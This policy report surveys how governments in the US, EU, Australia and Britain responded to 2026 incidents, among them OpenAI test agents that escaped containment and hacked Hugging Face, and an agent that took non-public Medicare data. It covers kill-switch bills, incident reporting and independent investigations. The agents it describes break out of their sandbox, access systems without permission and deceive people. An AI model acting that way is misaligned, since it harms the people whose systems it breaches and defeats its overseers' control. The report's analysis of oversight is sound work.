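Between July and early December 2026, governments mostly investigated AI companies and proposed new rules. The binding rules in Illinois and the EU came from laws passed before the Hugging Face break-in. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so OpenAI could decide for itself when to restart training.

| Date | Who acted | Action | Kind | Last known status |
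|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | US government | Suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models | Binding order | Lifted on 30 June |
| 6 July | Illinois | SB 315, which includes incident reporting | Binding law | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| 23 July | Members of the US House | AI Kill Switch Act | Proposal | In committee on 26 November |
| 23 July | Members of the US House | FRONTIER Act | Proposal | Revised outline on 19 November, but no new text a week later |
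| 2 August | EU | Start of enforcement for general-purpose AI models | Binding law | In force |
| August to October | EU | Requests for information from AI companies | Investigation | No breach found by mid-October |
| September | Senator Josh Hawley | Inquiry into OpenAI | Investigation | Opened |
| 16 September | Senator John Kennedy | Attempt to fast-track a separate kill-switch bill | Proposal | Blocked |
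| 25 September | US and China | Channel for AI incidents | Voluntary agreement | Next exchange due by November |
| 29 September | President Trump and six companies | White House accord | Voluntary agreement | No legal force |
| 30 September | Federal Trade Commission | Confirmation of an inquiry into AI companies | Investigation | Has demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 4 October | President Trump | Super Intelligence Force | Investigation | Report due in February 2027 |
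| 6 October | Australian Parliament | Hearing with OpenAI and Anthropic | Investigation | Final report out by 2 December |
| 16 October | Anthropic | Draft bill that would let a court halt a model | Proposal | Circulating among lawmakers in October |
| 10 November | Australian government | Mandatory safety standards and a regulator | Proposal | Legislation expected in 2027 |
| 18 November | UK House of Commons committee | Call for an AI safety bill | Proposal | Recommendation to ministers |

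### What the break-in cannot have caused

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, before the attack on Hugging Face began. The American order against Anthropic came even earlier. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that export controls halted access to Anthropic models on 12 June and that the company restored it on 1 July.

The Australian government listed its AI consumer safety priorities on 20 July, one day before OpenAI admitted its agents' role, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The list pointed to a future digital duty of care and future rules on AI safety at work.

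The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition regulator, has demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents on safety incidents, according to Inshe.tv. Axios reported that the inquiry was already under way when OpenAI disclosed the break-in, though the break-in may have changed what the FTC asked.

Inshe.tv also reports that California has more than 20 AI laws. This is weak evidence that California was responding to rogue agents, because the same wave of state legislation and lawsuits also covers subjects such as chatbots that harm children.

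The break-in probably influenced some of the bills in Congress. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's admission. The sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act cited the break-in when they announced the bill on 9 September, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. The bill would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking agents and monitoring their actions.

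### The bills in Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep a way of shutting down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems whose training cost over $100 million in computing. If a company offers the system to others, the bill applies only if the company also earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

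Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in about $110 million a day, so even the larger fine would be less than a fifth of that.

The bill would probably not have applied to the break-in. It covers only systems a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test, and most of them ran on a model the company did not intend to release.

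Senator John Kennedy tried to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which lets a single senator block a bill. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy refused because he thought another study could cause delay.

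The FRONTIER Act is broader and would require companies training the largest models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, developed it from a 269-page draft they had released on 4 June, so its main ideas can't have come from the break-in.

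Much of the argument over the FRONTIER Act concerns state law. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Trahan's outline of 19 November would instead let states keep laws with stronger protections. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and said the bill could be part of a package ready for a vote in December.

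CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes Anthropic's own draft proposal, under which independent evaluators would periodically assess each frontier lab and report any imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The proposals differ most in who could stop a model.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | If people can no longer control the model |
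| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | In an emergency, after consulting other officials |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | When a company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | When there is a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |

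Under Anthropic's draft, the danger must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The July attack was a cyberattack by a model outside its developer's control, but no one has estimated the damage at anywhere near $1 billion. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge that something much worse was about to happen.

The draft would bar every other official from suspending a model. Anthropic has an interest in that rule, since the government cut off access to its models by directive in June. But there is also a principled argument for involving a judge, who could stop officials from using a safety law to punish a company they dislike. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

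### The accord and the refusal to slow down

President Trump opposed slowing AI development throughout September. On September 14 he dismissed AI leaders' calls for regulation and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". On September 26 he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. On September 29 he and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred term for AI).

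Trump's refusal is compatible with his signing the accord, because the accord covers oversight, not speed. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the companies committed to four layers of controls and audits. He called the principles "morally binding", but they are voluntary, so a company that ignored them would mainly risk its reputation.

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, is supposed to turn the commitments into action. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the group's charter is to propose ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. The task force's report may therefore recommend no new laws.

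The task force has told AI labs to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). It is unclear what would happen to a lab that refused. On 17 October the task force was still only considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). Clayton was more definite about agents that hack websites, saying, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

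The United States also agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, Axios reported in September. Days later, Trump said he did not want to work with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on governing AI. The channel could still be useful without shared rules, because an agent that escapes in one country can attack computers in the other.

### Europe's information requests

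The EU had the strongest powers already in force of any government that responded. Since 2 August, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their summer incidents before the public knew, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission later judged these voluntary accounts insufficient and asked for more information, including details of outside evaluations and of how the companies monitor the use of their models.

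Accounts differ on when the formal requests began. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first to 29 August and does not name the recipients. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* describes requests to OpenAI and Anthropic that followed the advice of a scientific panel, which met on 9 October. Both accounts could be right if the AI Office sent requests more than once.

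It is also uncertain whether the EU's AI Act applies to the break-in. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A Commission official told reporters that the Act applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market.

OpenAI could argue that most of the attackers ran on a model it never put on the market. That defence would be weaker for the few that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale. The attack also happened about three weeks before the AI Office's enforcement powers began. By mid-October the Commission had neither found a breach nor imposed a penalty.

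### Australia and Britain

Australia planned some of the toughest rules after an incident that did little harm. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

The Medicare breach happened before the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI discovered it only in a review that followed the break-in. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August but did not report it until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days later.

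At an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and agreed that the agency responsible for Medicare might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not told it (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned. It plans a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents rapidly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply if a company's model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop.

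The Medicare breach broke no current law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, and police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. A parliamentary committee has since made 46 recommendations, but these don't change the law, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026).

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach's direct implications minor, so his government's plans are evidence against the view that only deaths or huge losses make politicians act. But Medicare is a trusted national institution, and the government was partly reacting to OpenAI's delay, which had angered it, rather than to what the agent did.

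The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to stop unsafe development. The committee wants a regulator that could pause risky training and tests and block releases. The AI Security Institute can't do this because it depends on companies' voluntary cooperation (Society for Computers and Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*).

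### What companies must report

Existing laws require reporting mostly based on how much harm an incident does, so they don't cover most of the known cases, which were level 2 failures.

| Rule | Deadline | In force | Would it have covered the Hugging Face break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes | Not clearly |
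| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | 72 hours | From the start of 2027 | Not clearly, because the definition is essentially the same |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | Yes | Disputed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | No, a bill | Probably not, because it excludes structured tests |

Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the American states' definition of a critical safety incident. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property. The Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding.

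A broader definition would have made little difference to when OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in. The company announced its agents' role one day after discovering it, well within a 15-day or 72-hour limit. But it didn't discover their role until a week after the attack ended, and a deadline that runs from discovery can't shorten that delay.

The Medicare breach is a better argument for deadlines. OpenAI discovered it on or before 12 August. Under a 15-day deadline, the Australian government would have known by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did, and under a 72-hour deadline it would have known by 15 August. Fischer and Presta give another example of delay. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and Google told the public almost two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

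The British committee wants companies to report near misses as well as incidents, which might have helped before July. OpenAI's agents had used a software flaw to reach the internet by 26 May, more than six weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. That escape would not have counted as an incident under a definition based on harm, but a near-miss report could have given an outsider a reason to ask why the runs were continuing. Such reports would help only if the regulator had enough skilled staff to notice the important ones among many trivial ones.

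### Independent investigations

In late July METR called for investigations into the root causes of AI agents' misbehaviour, led or at least closely reviewed by independent researchers. A report that an agent broke into a server, for example, doesn't explain why it did so. Investigators would examine what the agent did to deceive people, whether it would have gone further in other circumstances, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the company's planned fix addressed the cause.

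According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For a more thorough inquiry, METR suggests removing parts of the training data and checking whether the behaviour changes.

The outside inquiry that Wijk and colleagues published in August fell well short of this because it didn't cover new runs of the main research model or the model's training. None of the reporting rules in the table is designed to fill that gap. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, which is too long for a 72-hour report, but it accepts that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner.

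Kwon's explanation for the Medicare delay shows why reporting an incident and explaining its causes need separate deadlines. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, and had learned that it is better to share partial information (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). A law could require a short notice within days and a full account of the causes months later.

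### Cost, secrecy and liability

Searching for incidents is expensive. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, a rate of over $180 million a year. A large company can afford that, but a small developer could not. Most of the cost is in finding incidents, so a law that required companies to report only the incidents they already knew about would be much cheaper to follow, but it would also give companies a reason not to look for others.

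Technology groups complain that different rules in each state make compliance burdensome, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. A single federal standard would solve that problem, but it could also reduce what companies have to report if it overrode stricter state laws.

The need for secrecy is a harder objection to answer. A detailed report may show attackers how to repeat a break-in, and a search of training data would expose some of a company's most valuable secrets. Governments also have secrets to protect, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason Australia has not published its full review of the Medicare breach. Companies could send the details to a regulator in confidence and publish a summary, but the public would then have to trust the regulator's judgement.

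Liability can make honesty costly. A company does better to report an incident if

R < q × C

where R is what reporting would cost it, q is the chance that outsiders would discover the incident anyway, and C is what it would lose if they discovered that it had kept quiet. Suppose that C is $200 million and q is 5 per cent. The company then gains from reporting only if doing so costs less than $10 million. Kwon's admission about the Medicare breach suggests that q can be very low.

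Laws can change all three numbers. Fines for concealment raise C, and protection for whistleblowers raises q. To lower R, the Australian committee recommends barring regulators from imposing penalties based on information a company had to give them, while still letting them investigate independently.

That protection might not stop private lawsuits. Inshe.tv reports that the organisation LASST has already sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. But American prosecutors would struggle to use the main federal hacking law, which requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access.

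OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would accept mandatory disclosure. Kwon said a law could set the standard OpenAI had been trying to work out for itself (LBC, *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*). The companies' support makes a reporting law more likely. Negotiations will probably be harder over reporting near misses and giving investigators access, which would burden the companies more.

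### Public opinion

In August, the Australian firm JWS Research found that 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity, while 28 per cent were conflicted and 10 per cent unsure. By then, Australians had heard about the break-in at Hugging Face but not about Medicare. A single survey can't show whether the break-in changed opinions. Pollsters would also need answers to the same question from before July, and ideally from a country where the incident got little coverage.

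### Will a government block a release?

LEAP's experts and superforecasters, surveyed just before the break-in, gave a median 50 per cent chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The experts put the chance at 25 per cent by 2028 and 75 per cent by 2034.

The American directive of 12 June came close to qualifying, but the Forecasting Research Institute ruled that it did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. None of the later measures in the table of official responses qualifies either, because the EU had only asked for information, the British committee was still calling for a power to block releases, and the American bills had not passed.

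A US executive order may be an exception. It requires officials to vet the most powerful models for national security risks before general release, according to TechTarget's July article *OpenAI models escape containment, hack Hugging Face*. A launch that officials delayed under the order might meet the criterion, and the Forecasting Research Institute said it would watch GPT-5.6 for this reason. OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 Sol by July, so any restriction on its release must have been brief, but even a brief one could count.

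If no restriction has occurred, that is only weak evidence against the forecast, because a 25 per cent chance by the end of 2028 implies, at a constant rate, about a 5 per cent chance in the first six months.

The forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed to the EU's new enforcement powers as the earliest plausible trigger. Those who expected a late one argued that companies' voluntary restraint would replace government action. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra fits the second view, since officials have no need to block a model its developer is already withholding. However, OpenAI could reverse that decision without a regulator agreeing that the model is safe.
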